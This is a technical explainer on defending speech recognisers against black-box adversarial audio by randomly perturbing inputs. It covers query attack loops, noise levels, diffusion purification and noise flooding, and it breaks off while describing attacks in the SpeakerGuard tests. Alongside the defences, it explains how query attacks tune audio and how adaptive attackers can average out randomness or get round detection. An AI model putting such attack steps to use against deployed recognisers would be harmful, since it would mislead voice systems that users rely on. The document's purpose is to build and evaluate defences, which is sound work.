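# Random input preprocessing as a defence against black-box audio attacks on speech recognition

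## How a query attack works and what random preprocessing changes

Random input preprocessing is a defence for speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text. Before transcribing a recording, the defended system alters it slightly at random, for instance by adding faint noise. It makes a new random choice every time, so the same file sent twice can get slightly different answers. Ordinary users should barely notice, but an attacker who tunes a recording by trial and error has a harder time, because that method depends on comparing answers.

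The attacker wants to produce adversarial audio, which is a recording altered slightly so that a recogniser gets it wrong while people still hear the original. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the alteration from its weights and gradients (the gradient shows how each small change to the input would change the output). A black-box attack uses neither. The most important kind here is the query attack, which submits many inputs to the target and learns from the outputs.

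### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave over time. At 16,000 samples per second, a five-second clip has 80,000 of them. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps from samples to text. The system picks out the stretches that contain speech, removes high frequencies and cuts the rest into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame it computes features, a short list of numbers that describe the sound roughly as the ear perceives it. A neural network converts the features into probabilities for each character at each frame, and a decoder looks for a likely text. Some designs differ, such as the end-to-end models described in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), which merge feature extraction and decoding into one network.

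Many frame-by-frame strings decode to the same word. In DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, the decoder merges repeated characters and then drops blanks, so "llo_ckk" and "l_occk" both become "lock".

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen sentence, which means pushing a long run of frames towards the right characters in the right order. Some targets are also easier to reach than others. Abdullah and colleagues point out that "lock" is probably easier to turn into "clock" than into "open". Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, attribute the difficulty to the number of possible outputs, which runs to millions for speech, compared with tens or hundreds of classes for a typical image classifier. They attacked DeepSpeech with 100 short clips and a random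 two-word target for each. After 3,000 rounds of search, 35% of the clips produced the exact target, although the average similarity between the output and the target text was 89.25%. Many of the failures must have been near misses, so a defender's success rate depends heavily on whether a near miss counts as a successful attack.

### The attack loop

The attacker needs a number that measures how close the current recording is to the goal. This number is the loss, L, and lower is better. Taori and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the target phrase, added up over every frame-by-frame string that decodes to it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a phrase with probability 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9, and one with probability 1 in 100 has a loss of 4.6.

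A simple query attack then repeats five steps, starting from the original recording x. The current version is x_t.

1. Propose a small change μu, where u is a random pattern and μ, the search step, sets its size.
2. Query the recogniser with x_t and with x_t + μu.
3. Compare the scores by computing L(x_t + μu) − L(x_t).
4. Update the recording. If the difference is negative, the change helped and the attacker keeps it.
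5. Clip the result, so that no sample lies further from the original than an agreed limit ε.

The loop ends when the recogniser returns the wanted answer or the attacker runs out of queries. Other attacks carry out the steps differently. Some estimate a gradient from the differences in loss, and genetic and swarm attacks keep a population of candidates, but all of them rely on the comparison in step 3. A single round may lower the loss only from 4.200 to 4.197, and the attack works because thousands of these gains add up.

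### What the attacker gets back

An attacker with score feedback sees numerical confidences, while one with transcript feedback sees only the text. Score feedback can range from a single confidence value for a sentence to the model's raw output for every character at every frame. Taori and colleagues' attack read this raw output, although they describe a realistic attacker as one who sees only the transcript.

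*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) found that Alibaba, iFlytek and Tencent returned only the final text, while Google and Microsoft also returned confidence scores. Hiding scores makes the loop above much harder to run. Most small changes to the audio leave the transcript unchanged, so the comparison in step 3 comes out as zero and doesn't show the attacker which direction to move in.

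An attack can still succeed when the attacker sees only final outputs. Zheng and colleagues reached a 100% success rate this way on the commercial speech-to-text services they tested, using roughly 30,000 queries. They list the score-based attack of Taori and colleagues at about 300,000 queries. The search methods differ too much for these figures to show how much scores help an attacker, but they do show that a defence has to hold up whether the attacker sees scores or only final outputs.

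A threat model states what the attacker can see and do. It should also specify how many queries the attacker can make and what the attacker knows about the defence. Most proprietary services charge for queries, and Abdullah and colleagues add that a large number of queries can alert the operator. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive.

### Measuring the change and the damage

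The limit ε in the loop usually applies to the largest change in any one sample. Suppose an attacker changes three samples, on a scale from −1 to 1, from 0.100, −0.250 and 0.030 to 0.102, −0.249 and 0.027. The changes are 0.002, 0.001 and −0.003, so the largest is 0.003 in size. Under a limit of 0.002, clipping would move the last sample to 0.028. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used this limit in most of their tests in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, which studies systems that identify who is speaking rather than what is said.

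The signal-to-noise ratio compares the whole perturbation with the whole recording:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the original ÷ power of the perturbation)

Power is the average squared sample value, and the result is in decibels (dB). A higher result means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. For the three samples before clipping, the original has about 5,240 times the power of the perturbation, which gives 37.2 dB. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 14.37 dB for their attacks on commercial speech-to-text services, which means the speech has only about 27 times the power of the perturbation.

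The two measures can disagree. A change of 0.002 in every sample gives 34 dB on speech with an average amplitude (root mean square) of 0.1, but 14 dB on quiet speech with an average of 0.01. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can be used to predict for certain what a listener will notice.

Perturbations of the same size can also do very different amounts of damage. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared plain random noise with optimised perturbations under the same limit on how much any audio sample could change. They measured damage by word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. At a limit of 0.005, noise raised the word error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, from 5.25%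 to 5.51%, while a perturbation calculated from the model's gradients raised it to 76.78%. Random preprocessing depends on this difference, because a recogniser that tolerates random noise can have some added to every input with little loss of accuracy.

Suppose the correct transcript is "turn the kitchen light off" and the system returns "turn kitchen lights off now". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Extra words can raise the rate above 100%.

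Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, measure word error rate in three ways, and a defender needs all of them. Clean word error rate is measured on unattacked speech and shows how much the defence reduces accuracy for ordinary users. Ground-truth word error rate compares the output under attack with what the speaker said. Target word error rate compares that output with the attacker's sentence, so a low value means the attack worked.

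### Fixed filters, random preprocessing and the smoothed loss

If the defender puts a fixed filter g in front of the recogniser, every submission x becomes g(x) before transcription, and the attacker's score becomes L(g(x)). The same input still gives the same score each time, so the attacker can run the loop as before without knowing that the filter exists. Whatever the attacker keeps will have worked with the filter in place.

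Fixed filters can look excellent in a test where the attack doesn't send its queries through them. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites an earlier result in which low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies, recovered the original label for 90.11% of finished adversarial recordings. Chen and colleagues tested both cases with constant-bit-rate AAC compression in front of their speaker recogniser. Accuracy was 76.4% on recordings from a query attack made without the compression, and fell by 53.3 percentage points when the attack sent its queries through it.

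Most of the fixed transformations in that study weakened in the same way, but variable-bit-rate compression held up better against query attacks that went through it. Chen and colleagues suspect that its changing bit rate makes the score jump as the input changes, which misleads the search. So a fixed transformation can hinder the attacker if it makes the score erratic enough, even though the same input always gets the same score.

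Random preprocessing replaces g(x) with g_r(x), where r is the random part. The system must draw r afresh for every query, because if it drew r only once, at start-up, the attacker would face a fixed filter again.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), which studies image classifiers, explains the defence by noting that query attacks assume each answer is for the exact input submitted. In its example, the input is a single number, and the attacker queries 1.000 and 1.001 to see what a tiny increase does. The defender happens to add 0.08 to the first query and −0.03 to the second, so the model evaluates 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker thinks the input rose by 0.001, but it fell by 0.109.

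For added noise, g_r(x) = x + νv, where v is a fresh random pattern and ν is the size of the defence noise. Step 3 of the loop then computes

L(x_t + μu + νv₁) − L(x_t + νv₂)

with two unrelated noise patterns v₁ and v₂. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, again on images, argue that the strength of the defence depends on the noise ratio α = ν ÷ μ, the defender's noise relative to the attacker's step.

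Behind the scattered answers there is still a stable quantity. The smoothed loss is the attacker's loss averaged over the defender's random draws:

L̄(x) = E_r[L(g_r(x))]

Each query returns one noisy estimate of the smoothed loss, which is the average loss over the random preprocessing. If three submissions of the same file return losses of 4.31, 4.12 and 4.20, the attacker can use their mean, 4.21, as an estimate of the smoothed loss, and more submissions would make the estimate more accurate. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard adaptive attack on random defences, is based on this averaging.

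Byun and colleagues count it as an obstacle for the attacker that the smoothed loss differs from the loss of the undefended model. I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶a̶c̶t̶i̶c̶e̶

 that difference helps the defender less than it seems, because the recording has to fool the defended system, and for that purpose the smoothed loss is the right thing to minimise. Qin and colleagues treat it as the attacker's objective from the start. What the defender gains is that each reading is unreliable and that reliable ones cost extra queries.

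### Breaking the recording and corrupting the search

Random preprocessing can break finished adversarial audio, because the added noise disturbs a carefully tuned perturbation. It can also disrupt the attacker's search for a perturbation, so that the attacker never finds a good one.

Żelasko and colleagues found that random noise can break targeted perturbations on speech recognisers even when there is no query search to corrupt. They calculated the perturbations from the models' gradients. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised DeepSpeech's target word error rate from 5.1% to 80.1%, so the attacker's sentence mostly disappeared. The true sentence did not come back, as the ground-truth word error rate only fell from 102.4% to 98.8%. On a newer Transformer-based recogniser, the same noise raised the target rate from 4.0% to only 24.7%. The attack on that model started from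 a much larger allowed perturbation, which may be why so much of it survived.

Noise strong enough to disrupt an adversarial recording also makes recognition of clean speech less accurate. In the same tests, DeepSpeech's word error rate on clean speech rose from 10.9% to 20.9%. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) says the defence turns a problem of adversarial robustness into one of robustness to white noise.

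Disrupting the attacker's search should take less noise than masking the finished perturbation. The perturbation is the sum of many small steps, and noise too weak to mask the sum can still mask a single step. Byun and colleagues argue this for images, where noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered a standard classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures only from 76.13% to 75.47%.

The two effects need different tests. Making the audio against an undefended model and then playing it to the defended one measures only breakage. Letting the attack query the defended system measures both effects at once, so a low success rate could be due to either or both. Replaying the search's final recording with the preprocessing switched off can help separate them. If the recording now works, the search succeeded and the preprocessing was breaking the result. If it still fails, the search itself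 probably went wrong.

Against a transfer attack, which builds the audio on another model and plays it to the target without querying it, only breakage can help.

### What carries over from speaker recognisers and images

Much of the evidence on corrupted searches comes from speaker recognisers and image classifiers. The basic mechanism should also apply to speech recognisers wherever the attacker can see scores, because the attacker is still comparing two noisy scores, whatever the input is. But noise levels, query counts and success rates from one domain are at best starting points for tests in another.

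Speaker recognisers are closer to speech recognisers. They take in the same kind of waveform and often compute the same features, but according to Abdullah and colleagues, they output a score for each known speaker and have no decoding stage. The two are also designed to ignore different things, the speaker's identity in speech recognition and the words in speaker recognition. Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that results agree across these tasks, and some of their findings contradict earlier work on images.

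Image classifiers differ more from speech recognisers, mainly because a classifier picks one label while a speech recogniser produces a sentence. Image inputs are not always smaller, since a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, more than a five-second audio clip. Because the outputs differ, image results are least informative about targeted attacks that use transcript feedback, where noise may change a word, change nothing, or happen to move the text closer to the target.

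## Choosing the random transformation and measuring its cost

A defender can randomise the waveform or the features that the recogniser computes from it. Every option reduces accuracy on clean speech somewhat, so the choice depends on how much each one disturbs the attacker's loss for a given drop in accuracy. The defender can measure this disturbance directly by submitting one recording a few hundred times and taking the standard deviation of the attacker's loss. A transformation with many possible outcomes is of little use if they all produce nearly the same loss.

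### Added noise

The simplest option adds an independent random value to every sample, which means 80,000 values for a five-second clip. Chen and colleagues call this audio turbulence when the system scales the noise to a set signal-to-noise ratio. At 16 dB, the speech has about 40 times the power of the noise.

The alternative is to fix the noise level ν itself, which for Gaussian noise is the standard deviation. Unlike a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, a fixed ν adds as much noise to quiet recordings as to loud ones. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.016 on speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, but only 0.0016 on speech ten times quieter. Noise fixed at 0.01 would be 20 dB quieter than the louder speech and as loud as the quieter speech.

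Scaling therefore spares people who speak softly, but it also gives the attacker some control over the noise. The system adds less noise to a quieter recording, or to one padded with silence if it averages the power over the whole file. If the attacker's search step μ stays the same, the noise ratio α then falls. A defender can limit this by measuring the level only where there is speech and by setting a minimum ν.

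Chen and colleagues tried ratios from 2 to 20 dB on a speaker recogniser with ten enrolled speakers. They chose 16 dB because their selection rule gave equal weight to accuracy on clean recordings and accuracy under the weakest attack in the study. At that setting, accuracy on clean recordings fell from 99.8% to 89.2%, which is a large drop for legitimate users. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing defences in a laboratory, but an operator will usually want to limit the loss of accuracy on clean recordings first.

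### Band-limited noise and random resampling

The defender can limit the noise to part of the frequency range. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, white noise spreads its power evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz. If the defender puts the same power into a band a quarter as wide, the noise inside that band is 6 dB stronger and the speech outside it stays clean. The defender still draws a fresh noise pattern, but it has about a quarter as many independent values.

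Band-limited noise can disturb an attacker's search even when the attacker's changes lie outside the band, because the noise still moves the score. It is less likely to break finished adversarial audio whose perturbation lies outside the band, because the noise doesn't overlap the perturbation. An attacker who learns which band the defender uses can exploit this, so it would be sensible to draw the band at random too. In related work, Mendes and Hogan (2020) adapted the distribution of their noise to attacks that hide perturbations where people are unlikely to hear them, according to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*.

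Resampling lowers the sampling rate and then restores it, which removes the highest frequencies. Down-sampling and adding noise are early defences for speech recognisers. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, trace both to Yuan and colleagues, who tested them only against their own attack, CommanderSong.

Chen and colleagues always down-sample to the same rate, 0.45 times the original, and clean accuracy on their speaker recogniser was 91.8%. A random version would draw a rate for each query, which is only one random number, compared with 80,000 for added noise. If the defender picked from the 19 rates in Chen and colleagues' tuning range, the attacker would face at most 19 versions of each recording and could average over all of them. Fewer than 19 rates would be usable, because the lowest would remove much of the speech.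 Random resampling is therefore better as an addition to noise than as a replacement for it.

Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations, but not band-limited noise or random resampling, so defenders who want to use either one have to measure its cost themselves.

### Random clustering of feature frames

Feature compression (FeCo), which Chen and colleagues introduced, works on the features instead of the waveform. It merges similar frames in these steps:

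1. Compute the features for all N frames of the recording.
2. Multiply N by a chosen cluster ratio and round up, which gives the number of clusters K.
3. Pick K frames at random as the starting centres.
4. Assign each frame to a cluster with k-means, a standard method that alternates between matching frames to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its frames.
5. Replace the N original frames with the K averages.

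With 100 frames and a ratio of 0.2, the recogniser receives 20 frames. Only step 3 is random. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 starting frames out of 100, but many lead to similar clusters, so this number overstates the randomness.

FeCo reduced accuracy on clean recordings less than audio turbulence did. Accuracy was 94.0% when Chen and colleagues applied FeCo to the original features at a ratio of 0.2. It was 99.4% when they applied it one stage later, after the system had added measures of how the features change over time, even though the ratio was lower, at 0.1.

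These figures probably don't apply to speech recognisers. Ordinary k-means groups frames by similarity wherever they occur, so it could merge the two "s" sounds in "sits" into one frame. The order of the merged frames also varies from run to run. A speaker recogniser can tolerate this because it uses properties of the voice across the whole recording, but a speech recogniser depends on the order of the sounds. Chen and colleagues also tested warped k-means, which preserves the order and is therefore more plausible for transcription. It reached 96.7% clean accuracy at a ratio of 0.35. At that ratio, a speech recogniser would receive about a third of the usual frames and would almost certainly need retraining.

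### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise in small steps. Speech generators use such models to turn pure noise into a voice. AudioPure, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced, uses only a few of these steps to clean an incoming recording. It begins by adding noise:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

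Here z is a fresh Gaussian noise pattern, n is the number of steps, and ᾱₙ is a constant that starts just below 1 and shrinks as n grows. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation. The network then removes noise over n reverse steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way, and passes the result to an unmodified recogniser. This process adds at least as much randomness as plain noise does, but the network removes much of it, so the attacker's score may vary less than the added noise would suggest.

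Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on single-word commands. Their attacks included query attacks and attacks that calculated gradients through the whole purifier. Wu and colleagues report accuracy under attack up to 20% higher than with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples. Purifying the waveform worked better than purifying the spectrogram, an array of the sound's frequencies over time.

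Whole sentences are harder. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, put AudioPure's waveform purifier in front of DeepSpeech and tested 900 sentences from Common Voice, a public speech collection. They made the adversarial audio from the gradients of the undefended recogniser, so the attack did not account for the purifier. Character accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate. The results for their longest sentences (6 to 7 seconds) were as follows:

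| Diffusion steps | Character accuracy, clean speech | Character accuracy, adversarial audio | Exact target sentence returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1% | 24.7% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 74.0% | 35.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 44.4% | 0% |

Two steps are a complete defence, as Kühne and colleagues describe them, only in the sense that the recogniser never returned the attacker's exact sentence. Its transcripts of the attacked audio still had a character error rate of about 60% when compared with what the speaker said. On clean speech, two steps raised the character error rate from 13.9% to 35.2%. One step stopped nearly all the attacks and raised the clean-speech rate less, to 26%, which is still high.

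The noise schedule helps explain the damage. By the formula above, one step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.010, two steps 0.017 and five steps 0.039, assuming samples run from −1 to 1. Even one step therefore adds substantial noise for DeepSpeech, and the purifier evidently does not undo all of the damage.

On a consumer graphics card, purifying a long sentence took 1.67 seconds with one step and 4.84 seconds with five, compared with 2.22 seconds for DeepSpeech itself.

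Later purifiers change how much noise they add. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes WavePurifier, which extends the method to longer utterances with a hierarchical process. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes one method that sets the noise level separately for each recording. It also describes DAP, which skips the noising stage and denoises the submitted recording directly. DAP gives better audio quality but needs more time and a large set of adversarial recordings for training. Skipping the noising stage removes a major source of randomness, so such a purifier could clean up a finished perturbation well but do little to mislead an attacker who is still searching for one.

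### Transcribing several noisy copies

In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing*, Olivier and Raj repair the damage differently. Their system makes 16 copies of each recording, adds independent Gaussian noise to each copy, transcribes them all and combines the transcripts. It can also pass each copy through a speech enhancement filter, which estimates how much of the signal is noise and turns that part down.

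Combining the transcripts is the difficult part. An image classifier can take the label that most copies produce, but whole transcripts rarely match exactly. With noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj therefore used ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), a 1990s method for combining the outputs of several recognisers. It aligns the transcripts word by word and takes the most common word at each position. For example, if three copies are transcribed as "turn a light off", "turn the lights off" and "burn the light off", ROVER returns the correct sentence, "turn the light off", even though all three transcripts were wrong.

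The table gives clean word error rates on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. Without noise, the rate was 9.7% for DeepSpeech 2 and 5.7% for a newer Transformer recogniser.

| Recogniser and defence | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, noise only | 27% | 63% |
| with ROVER | 20% | 50% |
| with enhancement | 17% | 33% |
| with enhancement and ROVER | 14% | 26% |
| with training on noise | 11% | 16% |
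| with training on noise and ROVER | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, noise only | 12% | 35% |
| with enhancement | 9.1% | 19% |
| with enhancement and ROVER | 8.1% | 15% |

Voting on whole sentences gave no improvement, even with 100 copies, and averaging the model's raw outputs over 100 copies only reduced DeepSpeech 2's rate from 27% to 25%. ROVER reduced it to 21% with eight copies, but gained almost nothing beyond 16. Its running time grows faster than the number of copies, and Olivier and Raj consider more than 50 impractical. Reproductions should use the noise levels in the result tables, because one passage of the paper gives different values, 0.1 and 0.2.

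Olivier and Raj tested the defence with adaptive white-box attacks, which had access to the model's gradients. The attacks averaged 16 gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise, and calculated gradients through the enhancement filter as if it left the signal unchanged.

In the untargeted test, with the perturbation 25 dB below the speech, the word error rate was 100% for undefended DeepSpeech 2 and 59% for the version with noise at 0.01, noise training and ROVER. The targeted attack had no limit on the size of its perturbation and largely succeeded every time, so the useful measure is how loud the perturbation had to be. It was 27 dB below the speech against the undefended model, but only 14 dB below against the noise-trained defence at ν = 0.01 and 8 dB below at ν = 0.02. Olivier and Raj estimate that perturbations become hard to hear at about 20 to 25 dB below the speech,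 so listeners would probably notice the ones needed against the defence.

The protection came from the noise and the training, with very little from the ROVER vote. Without ROVER, the noise-trained model at ν = 0.01 had an error rate of 57% in the same untargeted test and needed the same 14 dB for the targeted one. ROVER reduces the accuracy lost to the noise, but it also gives an attacker who queries the system more consistent outputs. Enhancement seemed to add protection. For the model without noise training, it moved the perturbation needed for the targeted attack from 15 dB to 10 dB, though some of that gain may reflect the attack's crude treatment of the filter.

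These results show that finished perturbations have to be louder to survive the noise, but not how many queries a black-box attacker would need. The attackers had gradients, so they never had to search by comparing noisy scores.

### What can be certified for a sentence

Gaussian noise can sometimes support a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. If a classifier outputs one label often enough under noise, no perturbation smaller than a certain radius can change which label is most frequent. This doesn't work directly for transcripts, because no single sentence appears often enough.

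Olivier and Raj get around the problem with a yes-or-no question. They choose a reference sentence s and a limit k, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy has a word error rate below k when compared with s. Suppose the answer is yes with probability at least p, where p is above 0.5. Then the probability stays above 0.5 for every perturbation whose L₂ norm (the square root of the sum of its squared sample values) is less than

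R = ν · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is a simplified form of the formula in the paper.

With ν = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the radius R is only 0.0128. Over the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip, that allows an average change of about 0.000045 per sample, which is 67 dB below speech with an average amplitude of 0.1. A perturbation 27 dB below the speech, like those that fooled the undefended model, would have a norm about 100 times the radius.

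Even this small guarantee requires many transcriptions, because the defender has to estimate p from samples. If all 16 copies of a recording passed the test, the defender could say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.65, and the radius would shrink to 0.0038. Informative certificates need tens of thousands of transcriptions per recording, which Olivier and Raj could not run in a reasonable time.

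The certificate also leaves several things open:

- It doesn't establish that s is what the speaker said. In use, s would be the system's own transcript, which may already be wrong.
- It applies to more than half of the noisy transcripts, so an individual answer can still fall outside the limit.
- A small word error rate can hide a serious mistake. Dropping "not" from a ten-word instruction is an error of only 10%.
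- It assumes Gaussian noise at a fixed level. Audio turbulence changes the level with each recording, and FeCo doesn't add noise at all, so neither fits the proof as it stands.

Single-word commands are easier because the recogniser picks from a fixed list, so Wu and colleagues could use the ordinary classifier certificate for AudioPure. They report higher certified accuracy for AudioPure than for the defences they compared it with.

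### Training on noisy speech

A recogniser trained mostly on clean recordings performs poorly on noisy ones. If the developer adds noise to the training recordings and keeps the correct transcripts, the model learns to give the same text with or without the noise. The system can then tolerate much more noise when in use. In Olivier and Raj's tests, DeepSpeech 2 had an error rate of 16% at ν = 0.02 after this training, compared with 27% at ν = 0.01 without it. The training took one extra pass through the data, at the noise level that the defence would use.

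Żelasko and colleagues trained with noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 0.3. Before this training, their Transformer's word error rate on clean recordings was 4.4% without defence noise and 11.9% with noise at 0.01. Afterwards it was 5.6% in both cases, so the defence noise no longer raised the error rate, but the model was slightly less accurate without noise than before. DeepSpeech 2's error rate fell from 20.9% to 14.7% with the noise and rose from 10.9% to 13.2% without it.

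Too much of this training can weaken the defence. A model that ignores noise better probably also gives steadier scores, which help a query attacker. The defender should therefore use the improved noise tolerance to raise ν, and then measure again how much the loss moves.

Developers can train with other transformations in the same way. Chen and colleagues added FeCo to the adversarial training of a speaker recogniser for 251 speakers. Its accuracy on clean audio was 97.8%, compared with 95.7% for adversarial training alone and 99.1% for ordinary training.

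### How much noise recognisers can take

Most of these figures come from models designed in 2021 or earlier and trained on clean audiobooks. Żelasko and colleagues describe their baseline recognisers as hardly robust to noise and attribute this to the good-quality training recordings. They saw little effect at ν = 0.001, but ν = 0.1 raised both systems' word error rates to 70% or more, so the useful range for those models lay between these values.

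*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) used ν = 0.001 with a Conformer, a later type of recogniser. The clean word error rate barely changed, from 4.53% to 4.66%, but the noise gave limited protection. Against a seven-step gradient attack with a sample limit of 0.001, it lowered the error rate from 25.89% to 10.48%. Against a 500-step attack with a limit of 0.01, it didn't help, and the output was closer to the attacker's sentence with the noise than without it.

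Prescott and colleagues measured only a small rise in Whisper's error rate, which is encouraging for recent systems, but their figure covers only weak noise, with a standard deviation of at most 0.005. It is reasonable to expect a recogniser trained on varied, noisy recordings to tolerate more noise than the audiobook models did, but how much more needs to be measured at 0.01 and 0.02, the levels at which Olivier and Raj found strong protection.

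Published figures are an unreliable substitute even for the same type of model. For DeepSpeech 2, Żelasko and colleagues measured 20.9% and Olivier and Raj measured 34%, both on the first 100 recordings of the same LibriSpeech test set, with ν = 0.01 and no noise training.

### Choosing the level from a curve

The defender can choose ν by plotting clean word error rate against noise and reading off the highest level that users can accept.

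1. Set the limit before looking at any attack results. If the undefended recogniser has a word error rate of 5.0%, the operator might accept 5.5%.
2. Collect recordings that resemble real use, including quiet speakers, different accents, cheap microphones and background noise. Audiobook recordings alone will make the noise look cheaper than it is.
3. Measure the word error rate without noise, then at levels that double each time, such as 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016. Use the complete system, with any enhancement or voting switched on.
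4. Repeat each measurement with fresh noise. Joshi and colleagues' Conformer scored 4.66% in one table and 4.78% in another with the same noise setting. A test of 100 recordings with 20 words each has 2,000 words, so a difference of half a percentage point is only 10 words, and a larger test set is better.
5. Draw a separate curve for each group of users, and choose the highest level at which every group stays within its limit.
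6. Train the recogniser on noise around the chosen level and draw the curves again. Keep comparing with the original undefended model, because the training itself can raise the error rate.

Suppose the rates are 5.0% without noise, 5.1% at 0.002, 5.3% at 0.004, 6.2% at 0.008 and 9.5% at 0.016. With a limit of 5.5%, the defender would choose 0.004 and perhaps test 0.005. If training on noise brings the rate at 0.008 down to 5.4%, the defender can double the noise and stay within the limit.

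The curve shows the most noise the defender can accept, which may still be too little to hide the attacker's progress. To check, the defender should submit the same recording repeatedly at that noise level and compare the variation in the loss with the reduction from a typical attack step. If a step lowers the loss by 0.003 and the noise changes it by only 0.001, the attacker can still see most of the progress. The defender then needs a recogniser that tolerates more noise, or a different transformation.

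## Testing adversarial audio made without querying the defended system

Once the defender has chosen a transformation and a level, the easiest test is to make adversarial audio against another system, usually the same recogniser with the preprocessing switched off, and feed it to the defended one. This is the weakest test of a defence because it only measures whether the preprocessing breaks a finished perturbation. It is still worth running first because the same adversarial recordings can be used to compare every setting.

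### Noise flooding

Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, used random noise to detect adversarial audio rather than to repair it. They reasoned that a classifier tolerates noise fairly well on ordinary speech, so it should take less noise to change the label of an adversarial recording. Their method works as follows:

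1. Classify the recording as it is and note the label.
2. Raise the noise limit, which starts at zero, by 50. On 16-bit audio that is about 0.0015 on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. Draw a random whole number within the limit for every sample, and filter this noise to one frequency band.
4. Add the noise to the original recording and classify it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the limit reaches a maximum. The final limit is the flooding score.

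A recording counts as adversarial if its score is below a threshold. Rajaratnam and Kalita tried unfiltered noise and noise in four bands, each 2,000 Hz wide.

Rajaratnam and Kalita tested the method on a small network that recognises single words. The adversarial audio came from a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, run for up to 500 rounds to turn one of ten words into another. There were 20 recordings for each of the 90 word pairs, or 1,800 in all. The network still recognised 128 of them correctly, which left 1,672. Rajaratnam and Kalita used 816 of these to set the thresholds and 856 for the test, with 900 ordinary recordings in each group.

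The best detector fed all five flooding scores into a set of decision trees. Of the recordings it flagged, 91.8% were adversarial (its precision), and it flagged 93.5% of the adversarial recordings (its recall). Unfiltered noise alone did nearly as well, with 89.8% precision and 93.1% recall. The randomness doesn't seem to have mattered much, because a vote among preprocessing methods in the same group's earlier work had reached 93.5% precision and 91.2% recall.

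The precision figure also depends on the share of adversarial recordings in the test, which was almost half. The detector must have flagged about 72 of the 900 ordinary recordings, or 8%. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 recordings would produce about 94 correct detections and 8,000 false alarms.

Flooding would need changes before it could protect a system that transcribes sentences. Faint noise often alters a word somewhere in a long transcript, so a rule that reacts to the first change would flag a lot of benign speech. A threshold on the word error rate between the transcripts with and without noise would be more sensible. Flooding also draws only one noise pattern at each level, so the same recording can get a different score if tested again.

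Rajaratnam and Kalita warn that their results apply to the unmodified attack and may not hold against more complex ones. They note that adaptive attacks on image classifiers have beaten ensembles of weak defences. An attacker who knew about flooding could keep running the attack after the label changed, until the model still output the wrong word with a moderate amount of noise added.

### SpeakerGuard's tests on a speaker recogniser

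Chen and colleagues built a test platform called SpeakerGuard for their study of speaker recognisers. The main system was a pre-trained model from Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit, with five men and five women enrolled. It names one of these ten people as the speaker for every recording. The test set had 1,000 recordings averaging 4.3 seconds.

In the non-adaptive tests, Chen and colleagues made the adversarial audio against the undefended system and then added each defence. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong name counted as a success, and most could change each sample by no more than 0.002. They saved each adversarial clip as 16-bit audio before testing it, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation.

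The FAKEBOB and SirenAttack attacks query a system and use the scores it returns. FAKEBOB estimates gradients from the scores, and SirenAttack uses a swarm of candidates. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that follows the model's real gradients for a fixed number of steps. Kenansville distorts the recording by signal processing and needs only the system's final decision.

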